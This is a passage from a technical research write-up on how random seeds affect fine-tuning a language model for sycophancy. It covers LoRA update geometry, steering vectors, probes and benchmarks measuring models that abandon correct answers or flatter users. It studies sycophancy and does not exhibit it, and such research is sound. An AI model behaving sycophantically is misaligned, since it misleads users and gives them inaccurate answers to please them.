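Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, separate the two kinds of seed. They pretrained 278 small transformers, differing only in seed, on statements about geometric relations between cities, such as distance. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two regions. The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

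Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each with different data orders. Models that had clearly generalized or failed before did the same again, and only the borderline ones varied much. So in most cases the base model limited how the fine-tuned model generalized, though results differed greatly between base models. The experiment used tiny models and varied only the data order, so it does not cover the random initialization of a LoRA adapter.

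The borderline cases may reconcile these findings with BERT's. Perhaps the pretrained BERT was borderline on swapped subjects and objects, so the seed determined the outcome, but so far toward the wrong answer on passives that no seed helped. A base model would then limit how its fine-tuned versions behave on some inputs and leave their behavior open on others.

On that reading, the objection is probably right about the broad outcome of sycophancy training. Current chat models have been trained on a lot of flattery, and most seeds should make them more sycophantic on prompts like those in the fine-tuning data. The objection is less convincing for unusual prompts, where the base model may have no firm tendency and the fine-tuning data don't indicate how to respond. It also applies only to behavior. Updates D and E gave the same output for every input and were still perpendicular, so a base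 model could fully determine the behavior without determining the direction.

### Matching behavior before comparing directions

Suppose that all the users in the training data are proud of their work, and the sycophantic answers praise it. One copy of the model might learn to agree with whatever the user believes, while the other learns to praise the user's work. Both copies behave the same way on the training prompts. But when a user writes that her own poem is terrible, the first copy agrees with her and the second tells her it is wonderful. If the weight updates of these two copies have a low cosine, that may be because the copies learned different traits, so it would not show that one trait can lie in two directions.

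Before comparing directions across seeds, researchers should therefore check that the copies behave alike on held-out prompts. Some of these prompts should resemble the training prompts, and others should distinguish between traits that the training data don't separate, as the self-critical poet example does.

The copies have to be compared prompt by prompt, because two copies that are each sycophantic on 60 of 100 prompts have the same average but may overlap on as few as 20 prompts. A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so it helps to sample every copy several times and compare the disagreement between two copies with the disagreement between two sets of answers from the same copy.

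A small set of prompts can make copies look more different than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tunes of BERT-Base on a paraphrase task. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test examples. Most of the variation came from the particular examples in the test. For sycophancy, if two copies each answer 200 prompts once and flatter the user about 80% of the time, the difference between their rates has a standard error of up to four points from sampling alone.

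Behavior can vary between seeds by more than sampling error explains. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes LoRA runs with identical data and settings, in which the seed changed only the starting A matrix and the data order. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling variation. Two runs are therefore too few to establish how much the seed matters. Ten runs give 45 pairs, some of which will probably match in behavior better than others.

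With that many pairs, one can test whether pairs with more similar behavior also have more similar directions. If the cosine is low only for pairs that behave differently, the difference in behavior is enough to explain it. If the cosine is just as low for pairs that match closely, the same behavior probably corresponds to several directions. A study should also report the pairs that fail to match, because leaving them out would hide one of the seed's effects.

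Even a close match between two models' outputs is shown only for the prompts tested. Yang and Park trained two of their poorly generalizing models to imitate the outputs of one that generalized well. The two models' most likely next token then matched the good model's 83% to 84% of the time, up from 81%, but their accuracy after fine-tuning stayed at 7%. Training them instead to copy the good model's internal activations raised accuracy after fine-tuning to 28% and 27%. Models with similar outputs can therefore differ in how they respond to further training.

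## Whether sycophancy is a single trait

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviors, so it is hard to match two copies of a model for sycophancy. A sycophantic model may give up a correct answer when the user objects, side with the user's stated opinion, or flatter the user. If one internal direction produces all of these behaviors, looking for "the sycophancy direction" is reasonable. But if each behavior has its own direction, two copies can both be sycophantic and still have learned different behaviors.

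### How researchers measure sycophancy

Giving up a correct answer is the easiest behavior to score, because there is a right answer to compare with. In the SycEval test, a model answers a mathematics or medical question. If it answers correctly, the tester argues for a wrong answer, sometimes citing an invented journal article. The score is the share of these challenges after which the model gives a wrong answer.

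Agreement with a user's opinions can be measured even when there is no right answer. In a set of questions by Perez and colleagues, an invented user describes their background and views, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user's views would agree with the user about 50% of the time, so only agreement above that rate is a sign of sycophancy.

Flattery is harder to identify, since a compliment can be deserved. The ELEPHANT test covers the broader behavior of protecting the user's self-image. A judge model checks whether replies to requests for advice validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance, or accept a premise they should question, so a reply can score high without containing a compliment.

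*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied all three tests to three families of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table compares the pretrained models with the same models after supervised fine-tuning, which trains them on example answers.

| Model | Gives up a correct answer | Agrees with the user's opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
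|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% → 53.4% | 71.4% → 91.8% | 41.2% → 76.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% → 60.5% | 71.6% → 79.6% | 52.9% → 83.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% → 50.9% | 72.1% → 84.8% | 47.5% → 74.5% |

In every family, the first score fell and the other two rose, so whether training made the models more sycophantic depends on the test. Part of the fall may come from the format, because the pretrained models received plain text instead of a chat and often gave malformed answers. SmolLM3 also went through an intermediate stage, after which its rate on the first test was 24.5%. Supervised fine-tuning then more than doubled that rate, though it stayed below the pretrained model's.

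Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which stage of training makes models sycophantic. They found that most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Researchers have often blamed the later stage that trains on human preferences, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, but this stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. A team that fine-tunes a chat model for sycophancy is therefore strengthening behaviors that the model already has to unequal degrees.

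### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for three behaviors in a model's activations. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true one. In sycophantic praise, it compliments the user extravagantly, whether or not the claim is right. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that calls the user brilliant and answers 5 shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

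They built nine sets of arithmetic and factual questions, independently varying whether the user's claim was true and whether praise was present. They used only questions the model reliably answered correctly when the user made no claim, to avoid counting ignorance as sycophancy. To make the praise clearly undeserved, they had the user introduce themselves as, for example, a professor of mathematics, for whom subtraction is easy.

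In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the difference-of-means steering vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers but only about 0.07 by layer 25. They became somewhat more similar again after layer 30. The cosine similarity between the vector for praise and either agreement vector stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

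Directions can differ without having separate effects on behavior, so Vennemeyer and colleagues added each vector to the residual stream and counted all three behaviors in the output. In the table, the first number is the change in the vector's target behavior, and the second is the larger of the changes in the other two. Both are in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement vector | Genuine agreement vector | Praise vector |
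|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Each vector mainly changed its target behavior. The separation was weakest in Llama, where the praise vector's side effect (7.9 points) was larger than either agreement vector's effect on its own target.

Steering had much smaller effects on more natural questions. On a set about common misconceptions, the larger Qwen model agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time without steering. Strong steering lowered this only to 45.3% in one direction and raised it only to 52.7% in the other. Genuine agreement changed by at most 0.2 points, so steering still affected the two behaviors differently, but the difference was small.

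For the two kinds of agreement, separate directions need not mean separate mechanisms. Suppose the activations record just two facts about a reply: whether it agrees with the user, as a shift of +a or −a, and whether it is true, as a shift of +t or −t, with a perpendicular to t. Sycophantic agreement then lies at a − t and genuine agreement at a + t. If all four combinations are equally common, the two steering vectors are proportional to a − t and a + t, and their cosine is

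(‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²).

This cosine equals 0.99 when t is 7% as long as a, and 0.07 when t is 93% as long. The measured cosines could therefore also fit a single agreement signal combined with a truth signal that grows with depth, but the study did not test this possibility. Since a and t span the same plane as a − t and a + t, the cosines cannot show which pair describes the model better. The split between agreement and praise doesn't have this problem, though most of the evidence on praise comes from constructed questions.

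The cosine between two directions can also depend heavily on how they are measured. In the study, the Llama-3.3-70B directions computed from arithmetic and from general factual claims had a cosine of 0.68 at the last token of the reply, but −0.12 two tokens earlier. The model was the same in both measurements, so a comparison between seeds has to use the same questions and token position for both copies.

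### Factual and opinion sycophancy in two base models

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided agreement differently. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a false claim, then backs down when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, a model starts from a neutral position, then endorses the user's opinion. The researchers had a language model write 3,000 conversations of each kind, each ending in a curt objection such as "No, that's false." Gemma-3-12B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote the next reply. To compute steering vectors, the researchers kept 500 sycophantic replies and 500 that held firm for each model and kind of sycophancy.

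The factual and opinion vectors had a cosine similarity of +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, each measured at the layer where steering worked best. The Llama value is about seven times the typical size for random vectors with 4,096 entries, but the two vectors are still close to perpendicular. The steering results were similar, and the table shows the largest change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

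| Model and behavior | Steered with its own vector | Steered with the other kind's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, factual | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma, opinion | 80 | 82 |
| Llama, factual | 22 | 11 |
| Llama, opinion | 59 | 19 |

Baez and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize sycophantic replies from the activations. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random firm one, so guessing would score 0.5. On Gemma's factual replies, a probe trained on opinion replies scored 0.87, and one trained on factual replies scored 0.98. In Llama, the scores were 0.70 and 0.91. On opinion replies, the probe trained on factual replies scored 0.91 in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama, while the one trained on opinion replies scored 0.93 and 0.92.

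Whether factual and opinion sycophancy are one trait thus seems to depend on the base model. Which of the two a fine-tuning run learns may matter little in Gemma, where both lie in nearly the same direction, but it could matter a lot in Llama. Steering Llama with the two vectors separately could lower opinion sycophancy to 7% without spoiling the replies, compared with 14% for a single combined vector.

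The contrast between the models may come partly from their replies. A classifier given only the words of Gemma's replies, not its activations, reached an AUC of 0.97 on factual replies and 0.91 on opinion replies, almost as high as the probes. Gemma may use the same apologetic phrases in both situations, which could account for part of the high cosine. Each model also wrote its own replies, so the data differed as well as the model. Baez and colleagues averaged their results over five seeds, but these seeds determined how the examples were split for training and testing. They fine-tuned no language models, so their results don't measure variation between fine-tuning runs.

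### Attention heads and random directions

A steering vector for the residual stream does not show which components of the model produce the behavior. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, looked for those components in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They studied only one kind of sycophancy, giving up a correct answer. After the model answered a factual question, the user expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure. Gemma gave up 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%.

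Probes could detect sycophancy in many places, with an accuracy of 99.6% in the residual stream at Gemma's layer 15. But steering worked best in a few attention heads in the middle layers. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and these drew mainly on the user's objection and the model's apology. Steering them lowered the sycophancy rate to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama, while steering the residual stream left it at 41.2% and 44.2%.

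To check that the direction mattered, Genadi and colleagues also added random vectors. These raised the rate slightly in Gemma's attention heads, to 45.1%, but lowered it in Llama's from 51.7% to 42.7%, about a third of the reduction from the chosen direction. Some of the benefit in Llama may therefore come from disturbing the heads in any direction.

The sycophancy direction also differed from a "truthful" direction that earlier researchers had found in attention heads, with an average cosine of −0.22 between them. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made its answers more accurate but did not stop it from backing down. Other vectors can also reduce sycophancy, including some for particular roles that are nearly perpendicular to the usual sycophancy vector (see the section on steering). If there are several ways to change the behavior in a single model, two fine-tuning runs might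 use different ones.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar control in the residual stream. They computed a vector from 450 of the opinion questions and added it at layer 15 while the models answered 20 open-ended prompts. The prompts asked for agreement with a dubious opinion, praise for poor work, confirmation of a false belief, or approval of a bad plan. On a judge's scale of 0 to 100, the vector raised sycophancy by 26.5 points in SmolLM3, 27.0 in Tülu 3 and 7.2 in OLMo 3. Random vectors of the same length changed it by an average of +4.0, +1.0 and −3.6 points, respectively.

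Since the vector came only from questions about opinions, this looks like evidence that several kinds of sycophancy share a component. However, the judge gave each reply one overall score, so the vector may have increased agreement much more than praise.

Outperforming random vectors also doesn't prove that a vector represents sycophancy. On multiple-choice questions, both adding and subtracting the vector made SmolLM3 less likely to choose the sycophantic option. Yang and colleagues traced this to a strong push toward the letter A or B, regardless of which option agreed with the user. They had balanced the letters when computing the vector, but the push was far larger than random vectors produced. If two seeds shared a direction like this one, part of the overlap might be a preference for a letter.

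### How two seeds could learn different mixtures

Suppose that a training set contains both agreement and praise, and that the base model has a direction for each: u for agreement and w for praise, perpendicular and of length 1. As an illustration with invented proportions, let the first seed produce the direction 0.8u + 0.2w and the second 0.2u + 0.8w. The dot product of the two is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and each has a squared length of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Their cosine is therefore

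0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 0.47,

an angle of about 62°. A test that gave equal weight to agreement and praise could score both copies as equally sycophantic. Anyone who saw only that score and the cosine might conclude that one trait had ended up in two different directions. In fact u and w are the same under both seeds, and only the proportions have changed. Smaller differences matter much less: mixtures of 60:40 and 40:60 have a cosine of 0.92.

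The result also depends on the angle between the components. If their cosine is c, the two 80:20 mixtures have a cosine of (0.32 + 0.68c) / (0.68 + 0.32c). The cosines that Baez and colleagues measured between factual and opinion sycophancy give 0.94 for Gemma and 0.38 for Llama, so the same difference between seeds would be much easier to notice in Llama.

In practice, the proportions may not drift as far as 80:20 and 20:80. Praise and agreement use different words, so a model that had learned too little of either would predict the training answers poorly. Longer training should make the proportions more similar across seeds, at least on prompts like those in the data. The seed matters more when training is short, or when the last few batches happen to contain mostly one behavior.

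A team can check for this by scoring agreement and praise separately in every copy. It can also compute u and w in the base model and measure how much of each copy's activation shift lies in the plane they span. In the illustration, all of it does. If two real shifts had a cosine of 0.47 and lay mostly in that plane, the mixture of agreement and praise would differ between seeds, but if they lay mostly outside it, the mixture could not explain the low cosine. A simpler way to avoid the problem is to train on one behavior at a time, for example on answers that accept false claims without praise.

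No published study appears to fine-tune one model for sycophancy with many seeds and compare the resulting directions, although a search could have missed one. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned models on their own outputs for seven traits, including sycophancy, and reran some cases with new seeds. But they measured the strength of a trait in the model's answers, not the trait's direction.

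In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three pairs of Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, with one honest and one sycophantic version in each pair. He then gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the sycophantic version in all six attempts. Guessing would achieve that only once in 64 times, so the fine-tuning probably left some recognizable trace. But each attempt only compared a sycophantic model with an honest one, so Claude could have succeeded even if the three sycophantic models had changed in different directions.

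## Weight updates compared across seeds

How closely the weight updates of two sycophantic copies of a model agree depends on the fine-tuning method. With LoRA, we can roughly predict the agreement before training. The seed sets the starting values of the matrix A, so two adapters that learn the same behavior from the same data can be nearly perpendicular. Full fine-tuning adds no such matrix, so this argument doesn't apply to it (see the section on mode connectivity).

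### Why a new A matrix makes the updates nearly perpendicular

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to one of the base model's matrices, and let d be the number of inputs to that matrix. With plain gradient steps and learning rate η, full fine-tuning would first change the matrix by −ηG. LoRA can't make this change directly. Its update is ΔW = sBA, where s = α/r, so the chain rule gives B a gradient of sGAᵀ and A a gradient of sBᵀG. Because B starts at zero, A's gradient is also zero, and the first step changes only B:

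B = −ηsGAᵀ, so ΔW = −ηs²GAᵀA.

The r rows of A are random vectors with d entries each. When d is large, they have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so AᵀA is close to a multiple of P, the projection onto the space they span. The first LoRA step is therefore roughly a multiple of GP, which is the full fine-tuning step with its response to input directions outside that r-dimensional space removed.

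A second seed draws another A and produces GP₂ instead of GP₁. On average, projecting a fixed vector onto a random r-dimensional subspace keeps a fraction r/d of its squared length. If the two subspaces are independent, this gives

‖GP₁‖² ≈ (r/d)‖G‖² and ⟨GP₁, GP₂⟩ ≈ (r/d)²‖G‖²,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product of two matrices written out as long vectors. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the cosine between the two updates:

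cos(GP₁, GP₂) ≈ r/d.

With rank 64 and 2,560 inputs, each update has a cosine of √(64/2,560) = 0.158 with the full gradient. The updates share only their component along the gradient, so their cosine with each other is 0.158² = 0.025, an angle of about 88.6°.

The formula also accounts for the 0.0018 that Pulici and colleagues estimated for two rank-8 adapters with identical training signals. Their adapters changed seven matrices in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, six with 4,096 inputs and one with 14,336, and r/d averages 0.00175 across the seven.

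The derivation assumes that A barely changes, that training uses plain gradient steps, and that both runs receive the same gradients. If A stays fixed, the result holds beyond the first step, with the sum of all the gradients in place of G. In practice, later gradients depend on the updates made so far, and a new data order changes them further. Most training also uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales each entry's step separately. The value r/d is also only an average. If G has one dominant input direction, the cosine for a single matrix typically differs from r/d by about 1/√d, which is 0.02 in this example and almost as large as r/d. Averaging over a few hundred matrices reduces this deviation to about 0.001.

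On the output side, however, both adapters write within the same set of directions, because every column of GP is a combination of the columns of G. In the simplest case, G = uvᵀ, and the two updates are multiples of u(P₁v)ᵀ and u(P₂v)ᵀ. They share the output direction u, and only their input directions differ. This is why the two perpendicular adapter updates in the earlier two-neuron network both write to (1, 1).

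The case G = uvᵀ also suggests why perpendicular adapters can behave alike. Their responses to the input v are about the same size, because P₁ and P₂ each keep about r/d of v's squared length. Full fine-tuning would produce almost no response to a random input of the same length, but an adapter's response depends on the seed and is typically 1/√r the size of its response to v, or an eighth at rank 64. The two adapters should therefore agree closely on inputs like those in the training data and differ by small, random amounts on other inputs.

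### The same loss at two seeds

Nikolich and colleagues measured the input and output directions of the weight updates separately. They compared training methods at a fixed seed, and also trained each method with two seeds at three learning rates. Their adapters had rank 32 on a model with 2,560-entry activations, so r/d is 0.0125. The cosine between the two seeds' updates was 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. The cosine between the updates' strongest output directions was 0.99, compared with 0.07 for their strongest input directions.

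In the same experiment, removing all the incorrect solutions from the training data hardly changed the update by comparison. With the seed fixed, training on all solutions and training on only the correct ones gave updates with a cosine similarity of 0.996. As Nikolich and colleagues point out, much of the similarity between training methods in such studies can therefore come from a shared A matrix.

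Both cosines between seeds are well above r/d, probably because A moves. Once B is no longer zero, A also receives a gradient, which pushes its rows toward the input directions that matter for the task. Those directions are much the same under both seeds. Suppose that the gradient has a single input direction v, and that training moves A by a fraction δ of its length, all of it toward v. The expected cosine then becomes

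(√(r/d) + δ√r)² / (1 + 2δr/√d + δ²r).

With r = 32 and d = 2,560, moving A by just under 3% raises the cosine from 0.0125 to 0.07, and moving A by about 11% raises the cosine to 0.36. These percentages are only illustrative because real gradients have many input directions, but they show how a small movement of A can raise the cosine. A higher learning rate moves A further, which fits the measured rise.

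A low cosine can also have a completely different cause. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Nikolich and colleagues compared it with ordinary training at one seed and got about the same cosine as between two seeds of ordinary training:

| Updates compared | Cosine of the whole updates | Strongest output directions | Strongest input directions |
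|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, two seeds | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary training and DPO, one seed | about 0.06 | 0.11 | about 0.7 |

For rank-one updates, the cosine between two whole updates is the product of their output cosine and their input cosine. That rule comes close in both rows, where 0.99 × 0.07 is about 0.07 and 0.11 × 0.7 is about 0.08. Two seeds of one method gave adapters that respond to different inputs but write nearly the same output. Ordinary training and DPO gave adapters that respond to similar inputs, which their shared A encourages, but write different outputs. Someone who saw only the whole-update cosines might conclude that a new seed changes a model as much as a new training method does.

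The updates also agree across seeds beyond their strongest output direction. The median angle across seeds between the eight strongest output directions of each update was 26°, compared with 76° for unrelated runs. Nikolich and colleagues also found no loss barrier between the two seeds, so they regard the runs as the same solution.

### Four adapters for neuroticism

A group called persona-shattering-lasr trained its *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters* by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four times on the same 450 examples, changing only the seed. All four weight updates have nearly the same length. The group also compared them with adapters trained to reduce neuroticism.

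| Measure | Between seeds, same trait | Against the opposite trait |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | about 0.12 | about 0.03 |
| Principal angles | about 56° | about 79° |
| Normalized distance | about 1.33 | about 1.33 |

The four adapters are nearly perpendicular but not independent. The group's model card calls them "genuinely independent solutions", based on their angles and equal size. The adapters have rank 4, so r/d is about 0.001, and the measured cosine is more than a hundred times that. Unrelated random updates of this size would have a cosine even closer to zero, and random four-dimensional subspaces would typically meet at angles above 80°. The runs therefore moved toward something in common. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, four times the highest that Nikolich and colleagues used, which probably moved A a long way.

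They may have something other than neuroticism in common. Adapters that learned only opposite traits should have a negative cosine, but the cosine here is slightly positive. Suppose that each update is the sum of a part from the format of the training answers and a perpendicular part from the trait, and that only the trait part changes sign for the opposite trait. If the format contributes f to the cosine and the trait contributes t, then f + t = 0.12 for the same trait and f − t = 0.03 for opposite traits. This gives f = 0.075 and t = 0.045, so the format would account for more of the overlap than the trait. This split assumes that the two sets of adapters have equally similar formats, which is a guess.

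### Why weight distance makes a poor noise floor

The distances in the last row of the table are the same whether the trait is the same or opposite, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are always √2 ≈ 1.41 times that length apart. A researcher might use the distance between two seeds as a noise floor (the difference that chance alone produces) and count only larger differences as real. If the seeds used different A matrices, the floor would be close to 1.41, and almost no change in the training data could produce a larger distance, however much it altered the model's behavior.

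Weight distance can be a poor measure of behavioral change even when the seed stays fixed. In *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) trained adapters for an image model to detect flaws in microscope slides, such as ink marks and folds. They changed the training images in two ways. Removing those with marker ink left the false-positive rate on clean slides at about 10%, while changing the method that selects tissue lowered it to 1.6%. Yet removing the ink images moved the adapters almost as far in weight space as changing the method. For their noise floor, they gave identical inputs to models trained with different seeds and compared the activations instead of the weights. This comparison captures only the differences that affect the models' computation on those inputs.

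The random seed can have very little effect on what an adapter does. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, trained rank-16 adapters to predict brain activity in people watching television. Across 15 seeds, the correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged 0.3261, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. They also mapped how much video, sound and text contributed to the prediction for each brain region, and the maps from two seeds correlated at 0.996 or higher.

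Other tasks allow more variation between seeds. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *SeedLoRA* that adapters trained on the same task with different seeds often have complementary strengths, and they combine these adapters to improve performance. So two adapters from different seeds may be the same solution in different coordinates or two partly different solutions, and their cosine similarity will be low in either case.

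### A collection of personality adapters

The most extensive seed comparisons for traits come from an independent researcher's working notes. The notes build on *Persona Cartography* (Baines et al., 2026), which trained adapters to amplify or suppress each of the Big Five personality traits. Scaling an amplifying adapter by a negative number suppressed its trait. Combining an adapter that reduced conscientiousness with one that increased extraversion changed each of those traits about as much as its own adapter did alone, but the effects on the other traits were harder to predict.

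The researcher wanted to know whether a larger set of such adapters would have structure. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft post in the notes, describes 134 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, each trained for one adjective. A hundred of the adjectives are standard markers of the Big Five, such as "warm" and "cold", and the rest come from a broader list. For each adjective, a language model wrote a short description of a character with that trait, then pairs of answers from the character and its opposite. The adapter learned to prefer the character's answers. All 134 adapters started from the same random A matrix and used the same 445 prompts, so they can be compared directly.

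An earlier experiment in the notes, *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, varied data order and initialization separately. The researcher retrained five adapters with a new data order and the original A matrix, then trained all 100 from three independent initializations. In the later collection, he retrained 40 of the 134 adapters from a second initialization on the same data.

| Base model and rank | What changed | r/d | Cosine for the same trait |
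|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, rank 16 | Data order | Does not apply | 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, rank 16 | Initialization | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, rank 64 | Initialization | 0.025 | 0.018 |

Changing the data order rotated the update by about 31°, while changing the initialization made it almost perpendicular to the original. In the earlier experiment, adapters for different traits with the same initialization had an average cosine of 0.099, almost eight times the average for adapters for the same trait with different initializations. A sycophancy adapter could therefore be closer to a tidiness adapter with the same initialization than to another sycophancy adapter with a different one, and grouping adapters from several seeds by cosine would mostly sort them by seed.

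### Why the pattern of similarities survives

The cosines across seeds are tiny but highly informative. Each of the 40 retrained adapters had a higher cosine with the original adapter for its own trait than with any of the other 133. For each pair of traits, the researcher also compared the cosine between two adapters from the first initialization with the cosine between one of those adapters and a retrained one. The two cosines had a correlation of 0.997 across pairs, according to *Weight-space geometry*, the index to this part of the notes.

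The r/d derivation predicts this. Let Gᵢ and Gⱼ be the total gradients for two traits. If both adapters start from the same A, the projection shortens both gradients and their dot product in about the same proportion, so it leaves the cosine roughly unchanged:

cos(GᵢP₁, GⱼP₁) ≈ cos(Gᵢ, Gⱼ).

With two different A matrices, the calculation from the start of this section gives

cos(GᵢP₁, GⱼP₂) ≈ (r/d) × cos(Gᵢ, Gⱼ).

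Changing the initialization should therefore multiply the table of similarities by 0.025 and leave its pattern intact. *Full OCT persona replication* reports a measured factor of 0.0265, the slope of the line relating cosines across initializations to cosines within one. An earlier round of retraining, with slightly different loss settings, shows similar shrinkage. Adjectives for the same end of the same Big Five trait had a cosine of 0.24 within one initialization and 0.0059 across two, close to the predicted 0.025 × 0.24 = 0.0060. Adjectives for opposite ends had cosines of −0.08 within one initialization and −0.0027 across two.

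The derivation also explains why the retrained adapters matched their own originals. The most similar pair of adjectives, "composed" and "imperturbable", had a cosine of 0.59 within one initialization. Across initializations, that should shrink to about 0.015, compared with 0.025 for the same trait. In practice, the lowest cosine for the same trait exceeded the highest for different traits by only 0.0001, so a fixed threshold would have been a fragile way to match the adapters.

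The margin was small because the cosine for the same trait averaged 0.018, below the 0.0265 expected from the slope. Adam may explain some of the gap. Its early steps have about the same size for every entry of B, so they depend mostly on the sign of each gradient. If G has a single input direction and the steps use only signs, the expected cosine for the same trait falls to 2/π × r/d, or 0.016. For weakly related traits, the same approximation lowers the cosines within and across initializations by the same factor, so their ratio remains r/d. Both predictions are close to the measured values. Each run may also add something of its own to the update, which would lower the cosine between two runs but not the cosine of a run with itself, which is always 1.

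The assumption that A barely moves also holds fairly well in this collection. A moved by about 1.5% of its length, although an older page of the notes gives 4.5%. The researcher records this conflict in *Source contradictions*. If even a 1.5% movement had been toward one common input direction, the cosine would have been about 0.07, so the movement was probably spread over many directions.

The prediction is less accurate for a second stage of training, in which the researcher trained a new adapter for each trait on transcripts of the model speaking in character. For the 15 traits that he repeated from a second initialization, the cosine for the same trait was 0.067, well above r/d. He does not explain the excess in the notes, but it may come from the movement of A, which was about 10% of its length in this stage. The cosine for different traits also rose, from 0.002 to 0.014, so some of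 the excess comes from features that all the second-stage adapters share.

The researcher describes individual directions in the earlier experiment as "accidents of the random rank-16 slice". The derivation supports this for the input side. He didn't measure the output side separately, but both the derivation and the results of Nikolich and colleagues suggest that it would agree much better across seeds. Another page of the notes, *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo*, says that the directions "do not transfer" between initializations. This applies to comparisons by cosine, but every adapter is an update to the same base model, so adding it has the same effect whichever seed produced it.

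### What the shared pattern reflects

A correlation of 0.997 could reflect a stable map of personality inside the model that training finds from any starting point, or it could reflect structure in the training text. Every seed was trained on the same answers, so any structure in them would reappear each time.

The researcher tested this in the earlier experiment by running the training answers through a small embedding model, which converts text into vectors. For each trait, he subtracted the average vector of the rejected answers from that of the preferred answers. He then built a table of similarities between traits from these differences, without using any weights from the fine-tuned models. After he removed what all the traits had in common, this table had a correlation of 0.911 with the table from the weight updates. He had predicted that text would not reproduce the opposition between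 adjectives such as "warm" and "cold", but it did.

The text also matched the Big Five about as well as the weights did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the weights averaged 0.750 and the text 0.731. The weights scored 0.742 in a repeat of the test with another base model, Qwen3-4B. The researcher concluded that the adapters "faithfully encode the structure of their training text".

Two further controls in the later collection support that conclusion. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs made the structure disappear. *The null control arms* reports that when each adapter was instead trained on the complete data of a different trait, the same low-dimensional structure appeared, but each adapter's position matched the trait it was trained on, not its label.

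The text control changes the interpretation of the seed result but not the measurements, so the researcher is only partly right that it doesn't weaken the result. Weight updates for the same trait are still nearly perpendicular across initializations, and the pattern of similarities among them still survives. But the surviving pattern shows that LoRA reliably preserves relations among sets of training data, which is a weaker finding than a stable map of traits inside the model. The text accounts for about 83% of the variation in the weight similarities (0.911² = 0.83). The other 17% could reflect how the base model represents the traits, or information in the text that the small embedding model didn't capture.

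Separating the effect of the trait from the effect of the answers' wording would require training from a new initialization on new answers for each trait, preferably written by a different language model. If the pattern of similarities still appeared, the wording of one set of answers could not explain it.

The notes include a small experiment of this kind on sycophancy. In *Alignment-relevant traits in the geometry*, the researcher trained one adapter to be sycophantic and another to be obsequious, both starting from the collection's shared A matrix. The two descriptions that guided the training answers were about 90% identical, so he predicted that the adapters would be closer than any other pair, at less than 54°. The angle was 59.5° at first and 61.9° after he retrained them on slightly different prompts. The sycophantic adapter was closest to the one for "pleasant", at about 62°.

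Two adapters with the same starting values and almost the same target had a cosine of only about 0.5. That is much lower than the 0.855 for a new data order, though that figure comes from a different model and rank. The main difference was probably the wording of the answers, which the language model generated separately for each trait. So two teams that write their own sycophancy data might get clearly different updates even if they use the same initialization. If they also use different A matrices, r/d would reduce the cosine to about 0.013, compared with about 0.018 for two adapters that share their data.

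### The universal weight subspace

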